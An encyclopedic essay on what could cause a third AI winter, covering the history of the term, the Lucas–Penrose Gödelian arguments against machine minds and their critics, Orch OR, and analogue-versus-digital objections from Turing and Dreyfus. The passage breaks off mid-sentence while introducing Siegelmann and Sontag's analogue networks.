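# Fundamental obstacles that could stall AI and bring a new AI winter

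## AI winters and the kinds of obstacle that could cause one

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and interest in it fall sharply. Researchers launched the field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and funding and enthusiasm have risen and fallen repeatedly since then. Most histories count two winters, one in the 1970s and a longer one that began in the late 1980s. The current boom is based on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text, and has led people to ask whether a third winter is coming.

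One argument for expecting a third winter is that AI will run into an obstacle that no amount of effort can remove. The best-known candidate is some process in the brain that a digital computer cannot reproduce. Anyone who predicts a winter on these grounds needs separate evidence that the obstacle exists and that it would lead funders to withdraw.

A boom can end without a winter. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, compares today's boom with that of the 1980s and describes a winter in which research money dries up, companies shut their pilot projects, and researchers stop using the term AI in their proposals. He calls this outcome "disillusionment". Under "realism", the boom deflates slowly while people learn what the technology is good for. In an "explosion", the technology meets the high expectations and transforms the world.

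Not everyone agrees that there were two AI winters. The historian Thomas Haigh denies that there was one in the 1970s, citing the growth in membership of the main professional group for AI from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. But membership measures interest rather than funding, so particular laboratories could still have had their funding cut.

### Where the term came from

The term "AI winter" dates from the Cold War, when scientists were debating whether soot from a nuclear war would chill the planet. In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence met in Austin, Texas, during a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel held there. Drew McDermott of Yale, who chaired the panel, described a worst case five years ahead, though he thought it unlikely.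 In it, the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative had collapsed, the Japanese government had given up on its own computing project, every startup had failed, and researchers were hurriedly renaming their work because nobody would fund anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", so the phrase was evidently already in use.

Later accounts have muddled who said what. Umbrello (2021), in *AI Winter*, credits the term to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, and Roger Schank of Yale. An archived 2014 copy of Wikipedia's article *AI winter* also attributes the warning to Schank and Minsky, and other accounts name John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon instead of Minsky. The transcript shows that Minsky was not on the panel, and his name comes up only once, in an anecdote about a different event. Schank did give a warning, but it was Drew McDermott who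 raised the prospect of a winter. John McDermott was also there, but he argued that the fear was overdone.

The same accounts link the panel to a chain of events in which researchers turn pessimistic, the press follows, funders cut their budgets, and serious research ends. Nobody in Austin described that chain. Umbrello credits it to Daniel Crevier, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field. Schank rejected the press's role in it, calling the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He was scared of big business. Large companies were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had read a book or two. When those groups disappointed, he expected company presidents to complain at the level of the Secretary of Defense, over the heads of the officials who ran AI research.

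John McDermott did not see why disappointment should end the field's funding. He listed false beliefs a customer might hold, such as that every project will succeed or that a finished system never makes mistakes, and argued that losing them would leave the customer better informed, not hostile. People would keep paying as long as some of the systems proved useful. Ron Ohlander, who spoke for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, also expected government funding to continue. Both predictions proved wrong. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh writes that by the end of the decade the collapse was happening just as Drew McDermott had described it. Schank may still have been wrong about how it would come about, since Haigh gives more weight to the cost of keeping expert systems running.

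### A stall is not a winter

An AI winter is a decline in funding and attention, whereas a lasting halt or sharp slowdown in the progress of AI capabilities is better called a stall.

AI went through a winter after 1986 even though the technology kept improving. In *Between the Booms*, a later column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh reports that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak and did not bottom out until about 1999. At the start of that period, a mainframe needed a night to recognize one spoken sentence. By the end, software could transcribe continuous speech on a home computer, and in 1996 banks began to get cheque-reading machines that used neural networks. Much of this work went on under other names, and IBM did not consider its speech research AI, which helps explain how the field's reputation could sink while the technology improved.

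The Austin panel suggests that AI can stall without a winter. Schank told the audience that a DARPA official had complained to him of having more money than there were scientists to spend it on. He also said a former student thought doomsday had already arrived, because the conference had "no content". This is the testimony of two insiders, and a winter did follow within a few years.

Cyc is a smaller but firmer example. Douglas Lenat began the project in the early 1980s to give a machine common sense by writing it down as rules. According to Communications of the ACM, a private company took over the project in 1994, and the collection had reached 30 million rules by 2024. Yet IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* described Cyc in 2021 as nowhere near general intelligence. The project nevertheless remained funded throughout the AI winter.

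### Barriers of cost, method and supply

Obstacles differ in what it would take to get past them.

A resource barrier is one that computers could overcome in theory, but only with an impractical amount of time, energy or data. Early AI programs planned by searching through possible sequences of actions, and a general-purpose program of this kind would run out of time and memory long before it reached a decision. With ten options at each step, a plan of twenty steps has 10^20 possible sequences, and a machine that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years. A machine a thousand times faster could plan only three more steps in the same time.

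A barrier of method stops the techniques of its time but might not stop others. The perceptron, a learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt built in the late 1950s, had a single layer of adjustable weights between its inputs and outputs. Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 how little such a machine could learn. It cannot even recognise when exactly one of two inputs is on. Its output fires when the weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold. The output must not fire when both inputs are off, so the threshold must be zero or higher. It must fire when either input is on alone, so each weight must exceed the threshold. The two weights together then exceed it too, so the output wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

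Extra layers of artificial neurons remove the limit, but nobody had a good way to train them until a method called backpropagation came to prominence in 1986. A missing method can look like a permanent obstacle at the time. In 1983, a leading textbook by Elaine Rich gave neural networks two sentences and dismissed them because no attempt had succeeded.

Neural networks then met a barrier of supply, which is a shortage of data, chips, power or money that prevents existing techniques from being scaled up. By the 1990s, their advocates had a theory and increasingly cheap computing power but, according to IEEE Spectrum, not enough digital data to train networks for most purposes. The World Wide Web provided that data, and chips built for video games later provided more computing power.

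### Turing machines and barriers in principle

A barrier in principle would stop every digital computer, however fast or well programmed. Showing that such a barrier exists requires an exact account of what computers can do. The standard account was developed before digital computers were built.

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device that works on a long tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. The device reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules determines what it does next, based on what is in the square and the device's internal state. It can write a symbol, move one square left or right, and change state. Mathematicians now call this a Turing machine, and something is computable if a Turing machine can work it out. Turing also showed that one such machine can imitate any other by reading the other's table off its tape, which is the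 idea behind a computer that runs any program. Given enough memory and time, an ordinary laptop can compute the same things as the largest data centre.

For some problems, no program can solve every instance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that Turing devised his machines to prove this about one such problem. The most familiar example is the problem of deciding whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program H could always decide this correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text. D then does the reverse, running for ever if H's answer is "stops" and stopping if H's answer is "runs for ever". If D is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H answers about it. H is therefore wrong about D, so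 no program can always decide correctly whether a program will stop.

This is a real barrier in principle. But such a barrier would keep AI short of human ability only if people can do what computers cannot, and nobody has shown that a person can settle every case.

The Church–Turing thesis is relevant here, but people often infer too much from it. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church wanted to define what mathematicians meant by an "effective" method: a finite list of exact instructions that a person could carry out with pencil and paper and no ingenuity. The thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every such method. One reason to accept it is that the two men reached equivalent definitions by different routes, but it is not a theorem, because "effective" began as an informal notion.

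The Church-Turing thesis concerns what a person can do by following rules. It does not cover everything a brain does or everything that happens in nature. Jack Copeland, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, warns that recent writers on the philosophy of mind often misunderstand it. Pigliucci (2013) objects more pointedly that defenders of the view that the mind is a computation invoke the thesis as if it were a mathematical proof of their position, which it is not. Whether every physical process is computable is a separate question that depends on physics.

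Simulating a process means representing its state in symbols and repeatedly applying a rule that works out the next state from the present one. A weather model does this with temperatures and pressures at points on a grid. The method needs a computable rule and a state that numbers of limited precision can capture well enough. Such numbers never match continuously varying quantities perfectly, so the errors must stay small enough for the simulation's purpose. The purpose also determines whether a simulation can replace the real thing. A simulated pocket calculator can replace a real one because its sums are correct, whereas a simulated storm produces no actual rain. People who pay for AI to do a job mostly want correct outputs, like the calculator's sums.

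### When an obstacle would bring on a winter

An obstacle of any of these kinds could exist for decades without worrying any funder. It can cause a winter only if five things are true.

1. The obstacle is real. Minsky and Papert's limit on single-layer perceptrons was, and Rich's verdict on neural networks in general was not.
2. It blocks something that funders are paying for. Turing published his proof twenty years before the Dartmouth workshop, and governments funded AI anyway, because nobody was paying for a program that could analyse every other program.
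3. It bites before AI pays its way. Digital Equipment Corporation said that XCON, an expert system for configuring customers' computers, and a related program saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1989, though, it had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few other companies could carry such a cost.
4. There is no way round it, or none that anyone finds in time. Researchers once thought that a machine would need broad knowledge of the world to parse a sentence, since only someone who knows that fruit flies exist will read "fruit flies like a banana" correctly. Attempts to write that knowledge down failed. IBM got usable speech recognition without it, from word statistics gathered over a huge body of text.
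5. Funders come to believe in it. They may be slow to notice a real obstacle, or they may see one where there is only delay. Schank worried about the second mistake: AI might be able to deliver, he said, but take more years than anyone expected.

These five conditions do not include permanence. A data shortage that lasts eight years could start a winter if investors lose patience after four, while a permanent limit on what computers can do might not harm the field if existing systems earn enough. A proof that the brain does something no computer can do would meet the first condition, but it would not show whether the other four are met.

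As of early October 2026, AI is in neither a stall nor a winter. Measured capabilities are still rising, and the boom is far larger than the one McDermott worried about. Senator cites corporate investment of more than $252 billion in 2024, against roughly $1 billion in 1985, not adjusted for inflation. He also cites a finding that 95% of corporate generative AI pilots were failing, so the third condition could still be met.

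## The view that human thought cannot be computed

The best-known argument that AI faces a barrier in principle starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued that the theorem proves minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and concluded that the brain uses physics nobody has discovered. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas is right, nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a person, even in principle.

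### Gödel's theorem in plain words

A formal system consists of starting assumptions, called axioms, and fixed rules for deriving statements from them. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so checking a proof takes no ingenuity. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that every consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic leaves some true statement about whole numbers unproved.

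Gödel showed this by turning statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He assigned a number to every formula and to every list of formulas. "This list is a proof of that formula" then becomes a relation between two numbers, which can be expressed in the system's own arithmetic. He used the relation to write a sentence, G, that amounts to "the system does not prove G". Suppose the system did prove G. The existence of that proof could be confirmed by arithmetic within the system, so the system would also prove that G has a proof, which is the negation of G. A consistent system cannot prove both, so it does not prove G. Since that is what G means, G is true.

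This reasoning assumes that the system is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, the Stanford logician Solomon Feferman explains that ordinary arithmetic can prove that G is true exactly when the system is consistent. Anyone who claims to know that G is true is therefore claiming to know that the system is consistent.

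The theorems apply to computers because every program that prints theorems corresponds to a formal system with the same theorems, and every formal system corresponds to such a program.

### Lucas's argument and Turing's answer

Lucas argued as follows.

1. A machine has a finite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. The arithmetical statements it can produce as true are therefore the theorems of some formal system.
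2. If that system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, there is a sentence G that it cannot prove.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something the machine cannot, so the machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind.
5. The same reasoning works against every machine, so no machine is an adequate model of a mind.

Lucas argued that giving the machine G as an extra axiom does not solve the problem, because the enlarged machine is a new machine with its own unprovable sentence. Giving the machine a rule for adding such sentences forever does not help either. The rule becomes part of another definite system, and Gödel's method produces an unprovable sentence for that system too.

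Alan Turing had already answered what he called the "mathematical objection" in 1950. He accepted that each machine fails on some questions, but replied that people also get answers wrong, and that catching out one machine is not "triumphing simultaneously over all machines". Lucas thought this missed the point, because he was trying to show only that no single machine matches a mind, not that people are better than machines. He compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent has to specify one machine and stick to it, and Lucas then finds something it cannot do.

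That is a fair reply to Turing's remark about triumphing over all machines at once. It does not answer his remark about human error, because a person can see that G is true only by knowing that the machine is consistent.

### Whether people can know that they are consistent

The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that the machine can also prove "if this system is consistent, then G is true". A person can go further and conclude that G is true only by knowing that the system is consistent. That may be easy to know for a small system. But a system that captured all of someone's reasoning might be as complicated as a brain, and Chalmers sees no reason to think that anyone could determine whether it is consistent by examining it.

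According to Lucas, Hilary Putnam suggested to him in a private conversation that people may be machines, but inconsistent ones. A formal system that contains a contradiction proves every statement, so it has no unprovable G and Gödel's theorem does not apply. Lucas answered that human contradictions are mistakes, like the occasional malfunction of a machine, and that people withdraw them when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent system would produce any statement. This shows that people are not carelessly inconsistent, but their reasoning could still contain hidden contradictions. Lucas himself mentions that the everyday notion of a set turned out to contain one.

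Lucas also needed people to be able to assert their own consistency, which a consistent machine cannot prove about itself, according to Gödel's second theorem. He held that the theorem rules out only a formal proof from inside the system, and that a mind can argue informally from outside it. But if the mind is a machine, its informal arguments are part of what the machine produces, and the theorem covers them as well. His reply therefore assumes that minds are not machines, which is what he set out to prove.

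Paul Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a paper first published in 1967, found a related shift in the meaning of "prove". Gödel showed that the machine cannot derive G from its own axioms by its own rules, but neither can Lucas. Lucas can give a less formal argument for G, but it is not clear that Gödel's theorem stops a machine from doing the same. Benacerraf argued more broadly that the theorem refutes only combinations of philosophical views, so philosophers still have to argue about which view to drop.

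In his reply, *Satan stultified*, Lucas (1968) accepted that his argument needs philosophical premises. He also called it "dialectical", meaning that it is a method for refuting any particular machine an opponent proposes, and the opponent must propose one first. This is a real retreat, because the argument cannot refute someone who holds that the mind is some machine without claiming to know which.

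Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture that Feferman quotes, he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are "absolutely unsolvable diophantine problems". These problems concern whether certain equations have whole-number solutions, and "absolutely unsolvable" means that no proof a human could conceive would settle them. Gödel's theorem does not show which alternative is true, so an argument against machine minds has to rule out the unsolvable problems in some other way.

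Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics of *Shadows of the Mind*, granted that a machine might in principle capture all human mathematical insight without anyone being able to see that it was reliable, but he thought this far-fetched. He also recalled being disturbed as a student by the thought that some mathematical truths might lie beyond human reason, and being "enormously gratified" to find that Gödel had not proved this, though Gödel had not disproved it either.

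### Penrose's case against an unknowable algorithm

Penrose initially concluded that mathematicians do not establish truths using any algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning one that never yields a falsehood. Chalmers accepts this but thinks it poses no problem for AI, since people might be running a sound algorithm without being able to recognise it as sound.

To close this gap, Penrose argued that people could inspect the algorithm's axioms and rules one at a time and see that each axiom was true and each rule valid, because nobody reasons by rules that look dubious on inspection. Chalmers replied that a computer simulation of a whole brain would not divide neatly into axioms and rules. Logicians can always construct an equivalent set of axioms and rules, but a single "rule" in it could be as complicated as an entire neural network.

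One of Penrose's two answers concerned evolution. An algorithm for all human mathematics would have to handle questions that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and no such question affected whether our ancestors survived. He thought it more plausible that evolution had favoured a general capacity for understanding. But that capacity might be computable too, so he assumed part of what he needed to show.

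His other answer was that even if nobody can follow the inner workings of a finished AI system, the methods that produced it, such as learning in artificial neural networks, are known. "There is not supposed to be anything 'unknowable' about the procedures of AI," he wrote. This is true of the training method, but understanding that method does not necessarily enable anyone to tell whether the resulting system asserts only truths, which Penrose needs people to know before he can apply Gödel's theorem.

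### The argument from "I am F"

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a cleverer argument, which does not require anyone to inspect an algorithm. Penrose complained that of his nine critics only Chalmers had discussed it in detail. Let F be a formal system, and let "I am F" be short for "F captures every method of mathematical proof open to human beings". A mathematician could then reason like this:

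1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. Adding the true statement "I am F" to F gives a larger system, F′, which must be sound as well.
3. Since F′ is sound it is consistent, so its Gödel sentence, G(F′), is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But I have just derived G(F′) from the assumption that I am F, and F′ is supposed to capture everything I can derive from that assumption.
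6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The argument works for any F, so no formal system captures human mathematics.

Chalmers found no obvious flaw in the argument and called it much more worthy of attention than earlier versions. He eventually traced the problem to the claim in the second step that "my methods of proof are sound". With help from Daryl McCullough, another critic, he showed that a reasoner who believes this about itself runs into a contradiction, whether or not it is a computer.

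Suppose a mathematician is certain that her beliefs are consistent. Let S be the sentence "I do not believe S", which she can construct using Gödel's numbering method. If she believed S, she would notice that she believed it, but she would also believe that she did not, because of what S means. Her beliefs would then be contradictory. She can work this out in advance, and since she is certain that her beliefs are consistent, she concludes that she does not believe S. But that conclusion is S itself, so she now believes S, and her beliefs are contradictory.

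Chalmers concludes that Penrose blamed the wrong assumption. People may well be sound, but they cannot know it with complete certainty.

Penrose replied that the paradox comes from letting the mathematician judge any sentence. He restricted her official verdicts to statements that a particular computation never stops. For example, a program that searches for a whole number that is not the sum of four squares will never stop, because every whole number is such a sum. He then imagined a reasoner that gives the right verdict on every such statement and also privately believes that its verdicts are always right. Sentence S is not about whether a computation stops, so it never gets a verdict, and the contradiction does not arise.

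The restriction protects the reasoner that Penrose imagined, which, as he says, is not a computer, but it does not protect a computer. Suppose a program produces the verdicts. Someone could write a second program that goes through all of them, runs the computations they concern, and stops if it finds one that was supposed to run for ever but did not. "The verdicts are always right" then means that the second program never stops. The first program may give verdicts on statements of this kind, but if it is consistent, Gödel's second theorem prevents it from proving this one.

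The argument therefore leaves two possibilities, much as Gödel's did. Either human mathematicians are not computers, or they do not know for certain that their methods are sound. Penrose rejects the second because mathematicians trust their methods, and he thinks all of science would collapse if those methods were unsound. But a method can be sound without anyone being certain that it is, and mathematicians can continue to trust it because of long experience.

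### Mistakes, and two sympathetic critics

Drew McDermott, who had chaired the 1984 panel in Austin, was among those who objected that mathematicians make mistakes. He cited Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem, which stayed in the literature for some time. Penrose answered that such errors can be corrected, and that Kempe's attempt supplied an important part of the successful 1976 proof. Penrose's claim was about what mathematicians could in principle come to see, given time.

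Penrose then conceded that it might "seem not unreasonable" for actual mathematicians to be computational even though the ideal they strive for is not. He thought this left a puzzle about how they recognise the ideal at all. For AI, the concession matters more than the puzzle, because a machine that matched actual mathematicians would have reached human ability.

Some of Penrose's critics were inclined to agree with his conclusion. Feferman considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible. He observed that mathematicians find proofs through a mixture of rough reasoning and insight for which nobody has general rules, rather than by searching mechanically through the possibilities. But he said that Penrose's argument did not strengthen this view. He also found several technical errors in the book, which Penrose corrected, though Feferman did not think that the errors alone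 invalidated the argument.

The physicist Henry Stapp, who has proposed his own quantum theory of mind, argued in *Is Mental Process Non-Computable?* that Penrose's proof in *Shadows of the Mind* has a gap. To name the particular statement that a brain's algorithm cannot reach, a person would need to know the rules by which the brain works, down to the atomic level. Without that knowledge, that person can conclude only that some such statement exists. Penrose did not show that a computational brain could not reach this much weaker conclusion.

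### Why quantum effects are not enough

If Penrose is right that mathematicians do something no Turing machine can, their brains must contain some physical process that a computer cannot simulate. This conflicts with what Stapp describes as mainstream scientific opinion, that the known laws of classical and quantum physics govern the brain and that a computer with unlimited time and memory could simulate them to any desired accuracy.

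If the brain turned out to be an ordinary quantum computer, its thoughts would still be computable. Quantum computers can do some things much faster than ordinary ones, but they compute no function that a Turing machine cannot. Their basic units are qubits, each of which can be in a superposition, a combination of the states 0 and 1. To describe n qubits, an ordinary computer has to store up to 2^n numbers, one for each pattern of 0s and 1s. Each operation on the qubits changes those numbers by a known rule, which the ordinary computer can also apply. It can need about 10^15 numbers for 50 qubits and about 2 × 10^90 for 300, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Simulating the brain might therefore be hopelessly slow, but whether something is computable doesn't depend on how much time or memory it takes.

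Randomness does not support the view either. Measuring a qubit in superposition gives a single result, and quantum mechanics predicts only the probability of each possible result. *Turing Machines Cannot Simulate the Human Mind* (Muraleedharan, 2022) argues that a device that repeated this measurement could produce sequences that no Turing machine can compute. An endless series of coin tosses would almost certainly be such a sequence. But no one can use coin tosses to work out which programs stop, and random answers would not explain how mathematicians reach correct ones.

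Penrose therefore needs new physics, and he looks for it in the step from superposition to a single result. Standard quantum mechanics uses the Schrödinger equation to describe how a superposition changes smoothly over time. It uses a second procedure, called reduction or collapse, to replace the superposition with one outcome when a measurement takes place. Penrose thinks the two procedures are inconsistent and that physics needs a better theory whatever the truth about minds. In his proposal, collapse is a real physical event that gravity causes without any need for an observer. According to Einstein, mass curves space and time, so an object in a superposition of two places would put space and time into a superposition of two shapes. Penrose holds that this state is unstable and soon settles into one of them.

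Many physicists take the conflict between the two procedures seriously, but the further claim that collapse cannot be computed has much less support. Penrose acknowledges that the theory he needs "has yet to be discovered", and says his reasons for expecting it to be non-computable are far from conclusive. He also cites a very similar gravitational model, put forward by Lajos Diósi in 1989, in which the outcome of each collapse is random. Gravity could therefore cause collapse in a way that a computer with a source of random numbers could imitate.

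Penrose accepts that his Gödelian argument also works against the imaginary "oracle" machines that logicians study, which are Turing machines with an added device that correctly answers whether any given ordinary program will stop. He accepts that it works against machines with still more powerful oracles too, level after level, so the missing theory would have to go beyond all of them. He infers that understanding is "something very mysterious". Another possibility, close to what Chalmers concluded, is that the argument has little to do with computers and exposes a difficulty facing any precisely defined reasoner that tries to certify itself.

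### Orchestrated objective reduction

Penrose developed his ideas about the brain with Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, and they set out their model in papers from 1995 and 1996. In the model, which they call orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), the important events happen in microtubules, protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton.

Microtubules consist of a protein called tubulin, whose molecules can change shape. According to Penrose, large numbers of these molecules enter a superposition of different arrangements of shapes. Gravity then collapses the superposition, which he calls "objective reduction". The reduction is "orchestrated" because other processes in the cell tune the superposition beforehand. The collapse makes one arrangement actual in many microtubules at once, probably across thousands of neurons. This alters the strength of the connections between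 neurons and so affects what the person does next. Penrose and Hameroff identify such events with moments of consciousness.

The theory gives an approximate time for the collapse:

t ≈ ħ / E_G

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, which sets the scale of quantum effects. E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two superposed arrangements of mass. For a single object in two places at once, it is roughly the energy needed to pull two copies of the object apart against their mutual gravity. A larger mass or a wider separation increases E_G and speeds up the collapse. A lone electron could therefore stay in superposition for an extremely long time, far longer than a cat could.

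Penrose and Hameroff often use a collapse time of 25 milliseconds, which matches one cycle of a 40-hertz rhythm in the brain's electrical activity. Rearranging the formula gives the energy this requires:

E_G ≈ ħ / t = (1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds) / (0.025 seconds) ≈ 4 × 10^-33 joules

This is about a trillionth of the typical thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature. E_G sets the time of the collapse and does not have to exceed the thermal energy, so the comparison does not refute the theory. But such a delicate superposition would have to last for the full 25 milliseconds while much more energetic molecules jostle around it, and experiments would have to determine whether that can happen in a warm brain. In 1996 Penrose agreed with one critic, Stanley Klein, that keeping microtubules in a coherent quantum state was a real biological difficulty, and that spreading the state from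 one neuron to the next was a worse one.

Even a long-lasting superposition would not make thought non-computable. Penrose puts the non-computable element in the selection of one arrangement over the others, and says he never meant to put it in the timing. The formula for t does not describe that selection. An experiment could therefore confirm that microtubules sustain superpositions, and even that these collapse at the predicted time, without giving any evidence that a computer could not imitate the result.

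Penrose also finds it hard to see why carrying out a computation should produce inner experience, but Chalmers finds it just as hard to see why a quantum process in microtubules should. Chalmers separates what it takes to simulate a brain's behaviour from what it takes to make something conscious, since a computer might do everything a person does and experience nothing.

### What the view implies for AI

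Lucas and Penrose differ considerably in what they expect machines to be unable to do. Lucas accepted that engineers could build a machine to reproduce any given piece of intelligent behaviour, and that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect. He admitted that the question each machine fails on is "a rather niggling, even trivial, question". He also thought a sufficiently complex device may come to have a mind of its own, though he would no longer have called it a machine. His argument could be entirely correct without AI progress ever stalling, because practical uses of AI don't require a program to prove its own Gödel sentence.

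John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, read both of Penrose's books as arguing that nobody can build an artificial mind without new physics (*Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, 1995). Even on that reading, the barrier applies to present kinds of computer, and engineers who understood the new physics might build a device that used it.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that non-computability would make no observable difference. Everything a person says and does in a lifetime is finite, so some program could in principle produce the same output. Penrose replied that astronomers' observations of the planets are finite too, yet astronomers can still use them to test theories of gravity. A program that stored an answer to every possible line of questioning would also need vastly more memory than any brain, and whoever wrote the answers would need the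 understanding that the program lacked. Maudlin is right that no finite record of behaviour could prove that a person is not a computer. But Penrose's claim was about programs of a feasible size, and a person's behaviour can be evidence that no such program produced it.

Penrose expected that a computer without genuine understanding would, in most cases, "eventually be found out" under sufficiently sensitive questioning. *Shadows of the Mind* includes an imaginary conversation with a robot mathematician, and Penrose said he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could really talk with such ease and apparent intelligence. Unlike Lucas's claim about Gödel sentences, this prediction concerns abilities people pay for, and the performance of AI systems can prove it wrong.

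## The view that thought depends on living or analogue matter

Some critics of AI accept that known physics governs the brain but think a digital computer is the wrong kind of machine to do what a brain does. Some hold that thought depends on analogue processes, others that it depends on living tissue. Neither view relies on Gödel's theorem.

### Analogue and digital computers

An analogue computer represents a quantity by a physical magnitude that rises and falls with it, while a digital computer uses separate symbols. In an example from *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (Maley, 2022), an analogue electronic computer can hold the number 86 as 86 volts in a single circuit element. A digital computer holds it as the binary number 1010110, using a separate element for each digit, with five volts for a 1 and zero volts for a 0. An analogue quantity can also move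 in steps, as the second hand of a ticking clock does, although many people use "analogue" to mean "continuous".

Maley argues that the brain really is a computer, and probably an analogue one. Nerve cells in a noctuid moth's ear fire more often as a bat's call gets louder, so their firing rate represents how close the bat is. The moth steers away from the sound when the rate is low, and flies erratically or shuts its wings when it is high.

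Even if the brain is an analogue computer, a digital computer may be able to do the same work. Maley accepts that digital machines can approximate analogue computations, though by a fundamentally different method. The dispute is over whether the approximation loses anything that matters.

### Turing's reply

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called this objection the "argument from continuity in the nervous system". He agreed that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, meaning one that jumps between separate states. A small error in the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. A digital copy must round its numbers, so it would soon drift from the original.

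Turing replied that this would not help an interrogator in his imitation game, who exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He took the differential analyser, an analogue machine for solving equations, as a simpler case. If someone asks it for the value of π, it gives a slightly inaccurate answer that no digital computer could predict exactly. But a digital computer could choose at random among five answers, with these probabilities:

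| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| 3.12 | 0.05 |
| 3.13 | 0.15 |
| 3.14 | 0.55 |
| 3.15 | 0.19 |
| 3.16 | 0.06 |

The interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

Turing's reply works because imitating a system is easier than predicting it. An AI system that replaces an accountant has to do what a competent accountant would do, but it doesn't have to reproduce a particular accountant's exact words. The reply assumes that someone can find the right probabilities, which is easy for π and much harder for a conversation. Turing therefore removed a supposed barrier in principle but did not show that the program would be easy to write.

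### Dreyfus's case against digital intelligence

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known early case that digital computers were the wrong machines for AI. Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The alchemists' early success in distilling quicksilver from what looked like dirt kept them trying to make gold for centuries.

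Dreyfus attacked the assumption that all human thought proceeds in discrete steps. Some researchers defended it by pointing out that a neuron, like a switch, either fires or does not. Dreyfus answered that their physiology was out of date and quoted the biologist Theodore Bullock. Bullock had described how a synapse, the junction between two neurons, combines incoming signals in a graded way before the receiving neuron fires, and he concluded that a typical synapse was more like "a complex analog device" than a purely digital one.

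But Dreyfus also conceded that a digital computer could simulate the brain in principle. He reasoned that the brain obeys physics and chemistry, so engineers ought to be able to build a similar device, perhaps an analogue computer made of salt solutions. Someone who knew how the solutions worked could write equations for them, and a digital computer with enough memory and time could solve those equations.

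Dreyfus denied that this helped AI researchers' case. A chemical solution settling into equilibrium does not work through the steps that a computer would use to calculate the result, so the possibility of a simulation is no evidence that people think in discrete steps. The simulation was also impractical, he argued, because nobody knew the equations for the brain and even the simplest reaction would take a prohibitive amount of time to compute.

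That left the possibility of programming intelligence directly, without copying the brain. Dreyfus thought this would fail outside simple, rule-bound tasks, because a computer needs complete and unambiguous information and daily life does not supply it. He listed three things that people do and programs could not:

- People have "fringe consciousness", as when a chess player is vaguely aware of the whole board and zeroes in on one part of it without counting out every move.
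- They can tell which features of a problem are essential and which are accidental.
- They tolerate ambiguity, and use context to narrow down what a sentence means without first listing every possible meaning.

Seymour Papert, Minsky's co-author on the limits of perceptrons, wrote a long and hostile reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He accused Dreyfus of believing that no algorithm would work because Dreyfus himself could not imagine how one could.

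Papert's complaint fits one of Dreyfus's main examples. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines appear unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Dreyfus wrote that a machine scanning the figure point by point would register the lines as equal. That is true of a machine that measures only the lines. But a neural network receives the whole picture as a list of numbers, and the numbers for the arrowheads can influence its estimate of a line's length. Each number is explicit, yet no programmer has to state a rule about arrowheads. Dreyfus was right that information has to enter a digital computer in explicit form, but it does not follow that the computer can use only the features and categories that somebody has spelled out in advance.

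Dreyfus argued against digital methods, but he did not think that machine intelligence was impossible. He recommended that people and computers work together in the short run, and he thought that in the long run "nondigital automata" might have the three human abilities. He also admitted that nobody could set a limit on how closely clever digital techniques might approximate human results, although he thought the field's recent failures suggested that the limit was near.

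### Networks with infinitely precise numbers

A mathematical result from the 1990s appears to give analogue machines a power that digital ones lack. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, studied networks with a fixed number of artificial neurons. At each step, every neuron updates its value by this rule:

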